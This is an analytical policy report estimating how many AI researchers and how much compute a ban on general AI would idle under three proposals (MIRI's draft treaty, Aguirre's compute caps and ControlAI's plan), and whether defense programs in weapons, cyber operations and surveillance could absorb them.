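# Whether talent and compute idled by a general-AI ban would flow into defense programs

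## What a ban on general AI would stop and what it would leave legal

General AI can do many kinds of cognitive tasks, including some that nobody trained it for. Large language models such as GPT-4 and Claude are examples. Specialized AI, also called narrow AI, does one task or a small family of tasks, such as recognizing objects in images, playing chess or predicting the shapes of proteins. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to stop the development of general AI and leave specialized AI legal. Their main fear is superintelligence, or AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because they expect people to lose control of it.

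A ban on general AI would idle some researchers, engineers and data centers. Armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI for weapons, cyber operations and surveillance, and specialized systems for those purposes could stay legal. Defense programs might therefore take on the idled people and machines. How many would be available, and for what work, depends first on which systems the ban covers.

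Almost all of the proposals use two distinctions to separate what a ban would stop from what it would leave legal. The first is between training and inference. Modern AI rests on neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the network does its task well, and inference runs the finished network to get an answer. A government can stop training and still allow inference. The second distinction is between larger and smaller training runs. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP (floating-point operations), each of which is one addition or multiplication. Aguirre (2025) estimates in *Keep the Future Human* that training models like GPT-4, Claude and Gemini took roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Hardware speed is a different quantity, FLOP per second, and a slow cluster of chips can reach the same total as a fast one by running longer.

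### Where three proposals draw the line

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. The paper contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty sorts training runs by size.

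| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report with all code and data, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, approved techniques only |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the coalition's technical body grants a carve-out |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

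These limits are well below the level the field has already reached. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Aguirre's figures, twenty times the ceiling, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Nobody could train another model that large. Existing ones could keep running, since the draft allows inference on them, and their owners could still adapt them with modest further training.

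The draft also limits hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, must be kept at a declared, monitored site, though a company may still own it. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. A run on 16 H100s takes about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 would reach 10^24 in less than three hours, which is why the large commercial sites matter most to the inspectors.

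Limits on computation alone would become less effective over time, because better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues take from earlier work. Article VIII therefore also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose systems, training spread over scattered sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. This is the part of the draft that would put researchers out of work even if their work involves no large training run.

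The same article contains the main protection for specialized AI. Application-specific research that does not advance general cognitive capabilities is "permitted and encouraged". Its examples are medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modeling, and robotics for specific tasks. The technical body may also exempt self-driving vehicles, medical technology, and other activities that its director-general deems safe, even if they use more than 10^24 FLOP.

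The boundary is less clear than the list suggests. The article targets methods for *training* general systems, but in their commentary Scher and colleagues want the ban to cover inference algorithms too. Work that gets better results from an old model without changing its weights might be legal under the article but banned under the commentary. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is stricter because it has the same training limits but no clause that permits application-specific research. It restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models, including optimizers and data curation, which specialized teams also use. A group working on medical scans or drone footage could fall under the restriction by inventing a better training method for its own purposes.

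Aguirre's design restricts general AI itself less tightly. To prevent superintelligence, he wants a hard cap on the computation used to train a network and a second cap on the rate at which a system may run, both enforced by security features on the chips. He concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool and, unless it is quite low, probably would not stop general AI powerful enough to disrupt society. He relies on liability and regulation to address that risk. A developer would face the heaviest liability for a system that combines high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence, and lighter rules for one that lacks any of the three. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would not face the heaviest liability, nor would a very capable general system that only answers questions.

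Aguirre wants companies to build what he calls Tool AI instead, meaning systems that extend what people can do and stay under their control. Tool AI may include general-purpose AI at about the level of a competent human, as well as narrow AI. Much of the present industry could therefore continue, and a laboratory that is still allowed to build and sell general tools has less reason to let go of staff who might then move to defense programs.

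ControlAI, a campaigning organization, would ban superintelligence itself. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject a unilateral American ban on new data centers, which they regard as disarmament in front of China. But they want an international agreement to regulate and monitor what they call the "precursors" of superintelligence, which include computing power and existing AI systems. One penalty they suggest is export controls on countries that build data centers above a certain level. They give no figure for that level, so it is hard to say whether their plan would idle a large part of the industry or hardly any of it.

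In their case against the data center ban, they argue that if companies could not build new data centers, the money and talent would go into reaching superintelligence by other routes, through better algorithms or construction abroad. This is plausible when the law blocks one route but leaves the goal legal. It applies less to a ban on the goal itself. Companies would still look for other uses for these resources, but those uses need not be military. They could run existing models for customers or build specialized AI for civilian use.

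### What the proposals allow a military to do

None of the fifteen articles in the MIRI draft excludes military research or use, and none exempts the military. The training limits apply to governments as well as the companies under their jurisdiction, so a defense ministry could not lawfully take over a frontier laboratory and let it continue as before.

Article VIII would still permit specialized military work. Its examples are all civilian, but the list ends with "other specialized applications", and the test is whether the research advances general cognitive capabilities, not who pays for it or what it is for. A program that trains a network to pick out vehicles in drone footage passes that test about as easily as one that looks for tumors. Scher and colleagues even name image recognition among the obviously safe systems that a better definition of AI should exclude. They may not have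 had targeting in mind, but the permission as drafted covers it.

A defense program would face more restrictions as its training runs grew. Above 10^22 FLOP, it would have to report its code, give the technical body's staff supervised access to its data, and obtain signatures from one American and one Chinese inspector. An American weapons laboratory would therefore have to admit a Chinese official. The draft provides for the protection of classified data, but it is hard to imagine either military accepting these terms for a sensitive system. Washington or Beijing could also veto an exemption for a larger run. Military projects would therefore probably stay under 10^22 FLOP, where they need no approval, or use existing general models with little further training. Military inference would remain legal, and the draft anticipates less invasive checks at sensitive sites.

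Article IX could make it somewhat harder for researchers to move into defense programs. It suggests measures such as monitoring the employment of former researchers in restricted fields and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organizations, such as those running projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research. A contractor that hired a whole frontier team would be an obvious candidate for an auditor. These measures are optional, so it is unclear how much they would deter a secret program.

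The draft would also create work for intelligence services. Its verification depends on satellites, signals intelligence, cyber capabilities and interviews, and the United States and China would each check compliance separately. Article XII authorizes cyber sabotage and military strikes, as a last resort, against projects that pursue superintelligence. People who used to conduct training runs are well suited to recognizing a clandestine one from its power use or network traffic. Enforcing the ban might therefore account for some of the flow into intelligence work, without any new weapon.

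The closest thing to a restraint on military use is in an appendix, outside the treaty's articles. There, Scher and colleagues sketch a possible path to the treaty, which they call hypothetical and do not recommend as such. It begins with a joint US–Chinese declaration that includes a "No First Use" policy for AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Under that policy, both countries could still hire people and build the tools for such attacks.

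Aguirre welcomes a role for defense. He writes that national security establishments can use their expertise to make AI tools secure and trustworthy, and "a true source of defense as well as national power". By the same logic as for the self-driving car, his safe harbors would seem to suit an autonomous weapon with one narrow function, though he does not discuss that case. But he does not favor a general military exemption. He criticizes the European Union's AI Act for its limited reach, including its exemption of military AI.

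Leahy and Alfour address war more directly. They observe that existing AI already plays a critical part on the battlefield, from Ukraine to the conflict between the United States and Iran, and they treat this as a reason for a country not to give it up unilaterally. Unlike the other two designs, theirs includes sanctions, tariffs or embargoes on countries that put general-purpose AI into their armed forces' command-and-control loops. Because the penalty applies to general AI, militaries would remain free to use specialized systems for command and control, and the penalty might even increase demand for them.

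### Counting what could move

A legal opening for defense work does not yet produce a flow. For people, the flow has five parts:

**People who move = people idled × share with usable skills × share eligible × share willing × share hired**

A person is "idled" if the ban leaves them without legal work of the kind they did before. They are "eligible" for a defense job if they meet its citizenship and security clearance requirements; a clearance is the government's permission to see classified information. They are "willing" if they would take a defense job over the other jobs on offer, which would still include civilian AI jobs under a ban that leaves specialized AI legal. Whether they are "hired" depends on budgets and vacancies.

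For compute, the processing capacity of AI chips and the data centers that house them, the sum is shorter:

**Compute that moves = compute idled × share usable and authorized, up to the amount that defense programs demand**

Authorization is official approval for a computer system to hold classified or sensitive government data. If defense programs could use only a tenth of the suitable chips, the other nine tenths would not move to defense. Scher and colleagues also note that AI chips usually last only a few years, so an idle data center loses its military value while officials arrange the transfer.

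Each share in the first formula should be measured among the people who have passed the earlier tests, so willingness is measured among the eligible, and hiring among those who are both eligible and willing. Multiplying a survey figure for willingness by a census figure for citizenship works only if the two are unrelated. They probably are related, because citizens may be readier than foreigners to work for a country's armed forces. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban idles 1,000 people with usable skills, of whom 60 percent are eligible and 50 percent are willing. Multiplication gives 300 who are both, but the true number could be as high as 500, if everyone who is willing is also eligible, or as low as 100, if the two groups overlap as little as possible. Multiplying more shares can widen the range further. Figures measured among people who passed the earlier tests are scarcer than figures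 for the workforce as a whole.

The share of idled workers that defense programs hire also depends on how many the ban idles. If the programs have 2,000 vacancies, they can hire 40% of 5,000 suitable workers but only 4% of 50,000. Once a ban has idled enough suitable workers to fill the vacancies, a harsher one would not send more people into defense programs.

Both formulas describe a market in which people and companies choose. A state that uses compulsion can change several of the terms at once. It could conscript specialists, which would make their willingness matter much less, or pay for new programs and so raise the number hired. It could also relax eligibility rules and take over data centers. Scher and colleagues mention eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public purposes with compensation, as a way to consolidate chips under the treaty. Skills would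 change more slowly, because a language-model researcher ordered into a missile program would still have to learn about missiles.

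## How many researchers and how much compute a ban would idle

### The people

The MIRI draft has the closest thing to a count of the people a ban would affect. To gauge how many researchers inspectors would have to track, Scher and colleagues estimated that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started with the 2,708 contributors credited on six models: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, and 544 for three Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2). They nearly doubled that total because Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to include, and other companies may also have capable people.

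The method is crude, because a contributor list shows who received credit for one model, not who works at the company. Scher and colleagues also rounded up deliberately, because a monitoring scheme fails if it overlooks people. Rounding up biases the figure upward when it is used to estimate how many people would lose their work.

They also describe a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, that is critical to frontier development. Their evidence is an interview in which David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model. Much larger groups include the about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and the tens of millions who may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. The choice of group matters for defense programs because one large contractor could take in a few hundred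 people but not 70,000.

The companies have grown since that count. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which cites the company's S-1, the registration statement for its public share sale. OpenAI had 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*, which relays a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify. Together the two companies would have between 9,800 and 13,300 employees, depending on how much of its planned hiring OpenAI has done.

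These headcounts include nontechnical staff such as lawyers and salespeople. If 40% to 70% of the employees are technical, which is a guess, the two companies have about 3,900 to 9,300 technical staff. Adding the 2,238 contributors to the Google, Meta and Chinese models from the earlier count gives roughly 6,000 to 12,000. The lower figure is probably too low, since it leaves out xAI and assumes the other companies haven't grown since they published their lists.

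After a ban, many of these people would still have legal work running existing models, securing them and building products on them. Even the MIRI draft would let some restricted research continue under monitoring, which its technical body would classify as "Controlled" rather than "Banned". The draft leaves the boundary between the two to be set later, so any estimate has to assume one. Assuming that a ban would idle between half of the low estimate of technical staff and all of the high estimate gives a range of 3,000 to 12,000 people.

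Counting only AI companies misses researchers in chip companies and universities. The MIRI draft also restricts chip research. The main hardware companies employ about 900,000 people, and nearly all of them would keep their jobs because the draft lets chip production continue. But Scher and colleagues suggest that a few thousand may be crucial researchers. In universities, a professor who studies better training methods for general models would have to stop, and could not teach the banned parts either. If a tenth of the conference attendees did such work, that would be another 7,000 people, although some already appear in the company count. The number of academics available to new employers is probably smaller, because many could change topic and stay where they are.

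Headcounts are also becoming a poorer measure of research capacity. OpenAI claims in *Research acceleration* (2026) to have a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports from the S-1 that the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both claims are the companies' own, and lines of code are a weak proxy for research. Still, a program that hired 100 of these engineers might get considerably more work from them than it would have from 100 engineers in 2024, if it also had access to the models they are used to. A ban that leaves inference legal would allow that access.

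### The chips

To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's theoretical number of 8-bit operations per second with that of Nvidia's H100. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), from the research organization Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an estimate of a little over 15 million, so these figures go out of date quickly.

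Some of the chips were not yet running, because data centers need time to install them. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if the delay is one quarter and about 12 million if it is two. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the compute they use.

The laboratories that build frontier models use less of this stock than one might expect. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

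| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38% of the stock if 16 million were operating and 51% if 12 million were. The OpenAI figure is the most reliable, because the company disclosed the electrical capacity of its data centers (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same figure. The Anthropic figure relies on a memo that OpenAI wrote about its competitor. It is hard to tell which Google and Meta chips serve the companies' frontier laboratories and which serve advertising, recommendations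 or cloud customers.

The rest of the stock, probably more than half, is used to recommend videos, place advertisements, generate images, and run smaller language models and models that anyone can download. A general-AI ban would not affect most of these uses.

How much compute a ban would idle at the frontier laboratories depends on how they divide it between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and serving existing models, which would stay legal. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024, so R&D took almost three quarters of the total. The underlying figures come from documents that OpenAI showed to investors before the year was over, and they exclude what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products. By 2025, OpenAI's split was roughly even. Anthropic devoted a larger share to R&D that year, about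 60%. Epoch AI counts the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models as R&D compute, compared with about $2.7 billion for inference.

If the other three laboratories have a similar split, R&D occupied between 3.1 and 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or between a fifth and a third of the world's operating AI chips. With one million, a laboratory could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at the same time.

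The large training runs that discussions of a ban usually focus on use very little of the R&D compute. Epoch AI calculates that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute, or $500 million, paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data generation and other research. A ban on only the largest runs might therefore directly stop about a tenth of this work. To idle most of the R&D chips, a ban would also have to cover experiments, as the MIRI draft does through its approval rules and research restrictions.

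### What each design would idle

The table applies these figures to the three designs. It assumes that nobody has yet found another use for the people or the chips.

| Design | People idled | Compute idled, H100-equivalents at end-2025 | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty | 3,000 to 12,000 at AI companies, perhaps several thousand more in chip research and universities | 3.1 to 3.7 million | Half to all of the technical staff do restricted work; all R&D compute at the five laboratories stops |
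| Aguirre's compute caps with liability | Few at first | 0 to 0.4 million | Low end: the cap is above today's largest runs. High end: all final training runs stop, and they use 10% of R&D compute |
| ControlAI's ban on superintelligence | From few up to the MIRI range | 0 to 3.7 million | No threshold given, so the limits on "precursors" could be loose or strict |

The MIRI row could be too high, because it counts synthetic data and small experiments as idled, though some of them would remain legal. It could also be too low, because it leaves out every developer beyond the five, including the Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that world AI compute tripled in 2025 and expects a similar rate in 2026, so a ban at the end of 2026 might idle around 10 million H100-equivalents if the R&D share had stayed the same. That share has probably fallen, because the companies now serve many more customers.

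Verification could cause a larger error. All three designs allow inference, but the MIRI draft allows it only where inspectors can confirm that a site is not training a prohibited model. Where they cannot, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Scher and colleagues say that until remote monitoring matures, verification will probably require either people permanently on site or a shutdown. There might not be enough inspectors in the first months of a treaty, so chips used only for inference could be shut down too.

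This would idle more chips, but defense programs couldn't use them because they would have to stay off. The draft also describes closer monitoring of data centers that previously trained frontier models, whose machines are the most likely to fall idle. It would limit the speed of the connections between chips so that they can run models but not train them.

### Whether the industry would redirect them

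Aguirre expects the industry to find other work for most of these resources. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of *Keep The Future Human* about what to build instead of superintelligence, he argues that smaller models would still need huge amounts of specialized hardware for training and inference. Companies that could no longer make their models bigger would put their resources into making smaller ones better, more varied and more specialized. He thinks startups would have at least as much room as they do now, and he says people have explored only a small part of what existing systems can do. He gives no figures, but if he is right, little of the talent or compute would stay idle for long.

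The claim is plausible for his own design, because a cap on size leaves smaller models legal. It is less plausible for the MIRI draft, whose research limits also cover better ways of training small general models. Companies could still make their models more specialized, but it is much less certain that specialized products could occupy thousands of researchers who have spent their careers on general ones.

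Every design also faces a financial objection. Companies and their backers have paid for a lot of capacity because they expect models to keep improving. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on R&D, against revenue of roughly $13 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at more than $500 billion with six partners over a decade, and Mint gives $900.9 billion for long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with about half due through 2030. If a ban removed the expected gains, these companies might be unable to pay their suppliers, who would then have data centers without tenants.

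OpenAI's finances are less worrying than they look, because a ban would remove much of the company's largest cost, R&D. Without any R&D, OpenAI would have spent about $15 billion in 2025, not far above its revenue. That figure somewhat understates its costs under a ban, since part of its R&D presumably supports existing products and some of its computing contracts would remain in force. But selling access to finished models looks like it could roughly pay for itself.

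Paying half of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in contract commitments by the end of 2030 would take on the order of $100 billion a year. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Revenue would have to rise by about half to cover the commitments, before paying any staff. On the lower count of $500 billion over a decade, current revenue would be enough. Anthropic had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, so it could cover a shortfall for a while.

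The terms of these contracts make idle chips less likely. Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity whether or not it uses it, so it would have a strong reason to recover some of the money by cutting prices, serving more customers or subletting. A laboratory can find a tenant even for a very large site, as xAI did in 2026 when it agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. But Anthropic is also a frontier developer, and such tenants would want less compute after a ban.

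How much compute a ban would idle depends mainly on how fast demand for existing models is growing. Inference took about a quarter of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and half in 2025, while the company's total grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Applying those shares to the year-end totals gives about 100,000 H100-equivalents for inference in 2024 and about 870,000 in 2025, more than an eightfold increase. Inference would only have to double once more to absorb all the compute that OpenAI used for R&D. That would take four months at the 2025 pace, or a year if demand only doubled annually.

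Demand for compute seems to have stayed strong in 2026. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May, and that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter. Prices and revenue don't usually rise this way when there is idle capacity.

The weakness in this reply is that the models were improving throughout. Some new customers came because a newer model could do something its predecessor could not, and under a ban there would be no newer model. thezvi links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to its models having fallen behind OpenAI's. That is evidence that customers care about quality, but mostly about quality relative to a rival, and a ban would freeze the rivals too. We can't infer from it how much more people would buy of a product that had stopped improving. Businesses are still working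 out what to do with the current models, so demand would probably keep rising for some time, though it seems unlikely to keep rising eightfold a year.

New chips may then add more to the idle compute than the chips now used for R&D. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, so inference would have to grow very fast to fill the sites under construction. The MIRI draft would partly address this by letting its council limit chip production to replacements and a modest expansion. This would reduce the surplus of chips, but chipmakers would lose sales.

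OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for weeks in 2026, which is the closest thing so far to a trial of a ban. A company that expects to resume next month has no reason to dismiss its researchers or give up data centers it must pay for anyway. Staff can analyze old experiments or fix security problems, and the chips can serve customers or sit idle. Employees also have reasons to stay, since at Anthropic the cost of stock already awarded will be spread over an average of about two more years. Under a lasting ban, the stock might lose much of its value and the work would not resume, so the short pauses can't show how many people would leave or how soon.

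Companies could probably redeploy chips more easily than researchers. The same chips can train models or run them for customers, and the second use is growing quickly. Researchers who design training methods have no such ready alternative under the MIRI draft, and a company that stops training needs far fewer of them, however many customers it has. Within a year or two of a strict ban, several thousand researchers could therefore be looking for work while most of the chips they used were running again.

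## Which skills carry over to defense work, and who would hire

A strict ban might put several thousand researchers out of work, and some of their jobs have closer counterparts in defense than others. Model researchers design networks and training methods. Reinforcement-learning specialists train a model by trial and error, rewarding it when it completes a task. Cluster engineers keep tens of thousands of chips working together on a single run. Data teams collect, clean and generate the material a model learns from. Evaluators measure what the finished model can do and where it fails.

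The table matches these jobs to weapons, cyber operations and surveillance. The ratings are rough judgments.

| Job at a frontier laboratory | Weapons | Cyber operations | Surveillance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model research | Partial: small networks for cameras and radar are a separate specialty | Partial: existing models do much of the work | Good |
| Reinforcement learning | Good in simulation, weaker in the field | Good | Weak |
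| Cluster engineering | Weak | Partial | Good |
| Data | Partial: combat data is scarce | Good | Good |
| Evaluation | Partial: physical tests need other skills | Good | Good |

### Weapons

A drone cannot rely on a radio link to a distant data center, because an enemy can jam it. The network that recognizes the target therefore has to run on a chip inside the drone, and the chip has to be small, light and cheap. The Pentagon launched a program in December 2025 to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. That is less than $3,000 per drone, which has to cover the airframe, motors and camera as well as the chip. Frontier laboratories also shrink models to make them cheaper to run, so their researchers have some useful experience. But shrinking a language model to run on powerful chips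 in a data center is a different problem from making a network read a shaky infrared image in a fraction of a second on battery power.

Weapons programs also have far less data to learn from than language models, which learned from text already on the internet. Combat footage is scarce, and armed forces tend to keep it secret. Simulation can fill part of the gap, and some laboratory data teams know how to generate artificial training material. Chinese contracts show demand for such work. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), covers 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), awarded in 2023 and 2024. Under one contract, Tsinghua University was to write software that generates virtual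 targets for drones.

Reinforcement learning has a more direct use in steering drones and coordinating groups of them. Beijing Jiaotong University won a PLA contract for software to analyze the uncertainty of reinforcement-learning systems and an environment for verifying them. Specialists at AI labs know these methods, but they have mostly applied them to tasks that a computer can grade, such as programming and mathematics. An evaluator can run thousands of tests on a language model overnight, but weapons take much longer to test because they require a range, a target, suitable weather and permission to fire.

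Engineers who work on self-driving cars are probably a better match. According to DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), the technology executives who joined a US Army reserve unit in 2025 helped apply commercial work on self-driving cars to aerial and maritime robots. Weapons programs need these engineers most, but they would be among the least available, because even the MIRI draft would probably leave most of them in their jobs.

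### Cyber operations and surveillance

Cyber programs could make better use of the idled researchers. Finding a flaw in a program, writing code to exploit it and moving from one computer to the next mostly involve text and code, and general language models already do such work. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, measures how far general models get when attacking simulated networks. An intelligence agency could lawfully keep running such a model after a ban.

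The agency would then need people who can get more out of a model that no longer improves. They would connect it to software tools, break a long operation into steps, and catch its mistakes before an opponent does. Reinforcement-learning specialists, data teams and evaluators do this kind of work now. A ban might make them more valuable to the agency, which today can wait a few months for a better model. But the MIRI draft's limits on further training, and perhaps on inference algorithms, would restrict how much they could do. Training language models also doesn't teach anyone to run an operation without being noticed, so the researchers would need colleagues who know how.

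Surveillance needs many of the same people. An intelligence service can collect far more recordings than its analysts could play back. General models can transcribe and translate the speech, describe the video, and let analysts search all of it by asking questions in plain language. Data teams at AI labs have sorted and filtered a large part of the public internet, and cluster engineers know how to run models over that much material.

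The PLA already buys such work from a private company. iFlytek Digital, which has close ties to the speech-recognition company iFlytek, won 20 of the contracts that McFaul and colleagues examined, more than any other supplier that does not report state ownership. One was for a system to process and translate speech. iFlytek helped develop China's first mass system for automated voice recognition and monitoring and played a key part in surveillance programs in Xinjiang and Tibet.

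In the United States, the closest counterpart may be Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps the military combine and search intelligence from many sources. The staffing firm KORE1 reports that the Pentagon made Maven a program of record in March 2026, so it has its own line in the multiyear budget. Palantir can therefore hire with more confidence than a company that depends on a one-year trial.

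### The American budget

In April 2026, the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group (DAWG), up from the $225.9 million it received the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes DAWG as a little-known office that tests and evaluates systems with US commandos. Only $1 billion of the request was in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The rest depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. The same reconciliation request includes $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That money could create work for cluster engineers, whose skills are of little use to a drone program.

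By mid-October, Congress had not approved the money. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026) reports that the House had passed a resolution for a much smaller defense package of $60 billion, mainly to replace munitions and pay for current conflicts. The government was running on stopgap funding, and Defense Daily's *Hegseth Pushes For Reconciliation With At Least $350 Billion For Defense* (2026) called the prospects for another reconciliation bill tenuous. The bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would provide $6.2 billion for drones and defenses against them, including an extra $3 billion for DAWG.

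Even the full request would mostly buy equipment. ExecutiveGov gives this breakdown of the $53.6 billion sought for drones through reconciliation:

| Purpose | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defenses against drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying forces under attack | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.5 |
| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Collaborative autonomy, meaning machines that work together with little human control, is the item closest to AI research. If a fifth of its funding paid for AI specialists at $500,000 a year each, including overhead, the Pentagon could employ 1,800 for a year. If Congress provided only the Senate's extra $3 billion and the Pentagon divided it in the same proportions, it could employ about 100. Both the fifth and the $500,000 are guesses, but the gap between the two results comes from how much Congress provides. A Pentagon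 official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the whole $70 billion for drones and counter-drone systems would go into existing systems and technologies, which suggests that a fifth may be too high.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress rejects the package, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap drones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth described about $50 billion for autonomous systems as a one-time investment, while the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* argues that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady annual increases. The committee's argument is especially strong for research staff, because a contractor can spend a single year's money on drones but would be reckless to build a permanent research group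 on it.

### Jobs and pay

Defense startups can hire without waiting for Congress, at least for a while. Fortune (2026) reports that venture capital funds put a record $19.8 billion into defense technology in the first quarter of 2026, up from $5.7 billion in the same quarter of 2024. Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, has more than 6,200 employees and added more than 1,000 in nine months, according to *One in Four Senior Backend Engineers Now Eyeing Defense-Tech Roles* (Nair, 2026), an article on a recruiter's blog. That is about 1,300 a year. If one in ten of those jobs suited a frontier researcher, which is again a guess, Anduril could take about 130 a year. Nair also claims that one in four senior candidates for server software jobs is looking at defense technology, up from one in fifteen in 2022. A recruiter has an interest in describing a lively market, and these applicants would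 compete with the idled researchers for some of the same jobs.

The established defense industry hires many more technical workers than the startups. *The Race for U.S. Technical Talent* (Gehlhaus, Ryseff and Corrigan, 2023), another CSET study, used LinkedIn profiles to track technical workers as they changed employers from 1998 to 2021. In the last four years of that period, defense contractors filled about 147,000 technical positions and the Department of Defense filled another 29,000. That is about 44,000 a year, so an idled group of 3,000 to 12,000 would equal 7% to 27% of one year's hiring.

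The 44,000 technical jobs are weak evidence that defense could take everyone, because the study counts most computer and mathematical occupations as technical, including software developers and database administrators. Very few of the jobs would have required someone who could design a training method for a frontier model. An idled researcher could take an ordinary software job at a contractor, but would have little reason to prefer it to a similar job elsewhere.

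Low pay would hinder hiring by the government more than by its contractors. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal employees, stops a little below $200,000 a year, though some specialists can earn more under other rules. Scale AI, which supplies data and AI systems to the military, advertised for an IT systems engineer in Washington at $171,200 to $214,000, according to the recruiter Zero G Talent. The top of that range exceeds the General Schedule limit, even though the job is not for an AI researcher. Frontier laboratories pay their researchers far more, much of it in stock. A ban would narrow the gap, because the stock might lose much of its value and thousands of people would compete for the remaining research jobs.

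Part-time service avoids the pay problem because people can keep their civilian salaries. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) announced a unit in which senior technology executives advise the Army as part-time reserve officers. The first four included Kevin Weil, formerly OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, formerly its chief research officer, according to Sandboxx's *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (2026). Three more joined in June 2026, including Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. The Navy plans a similar program, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026).

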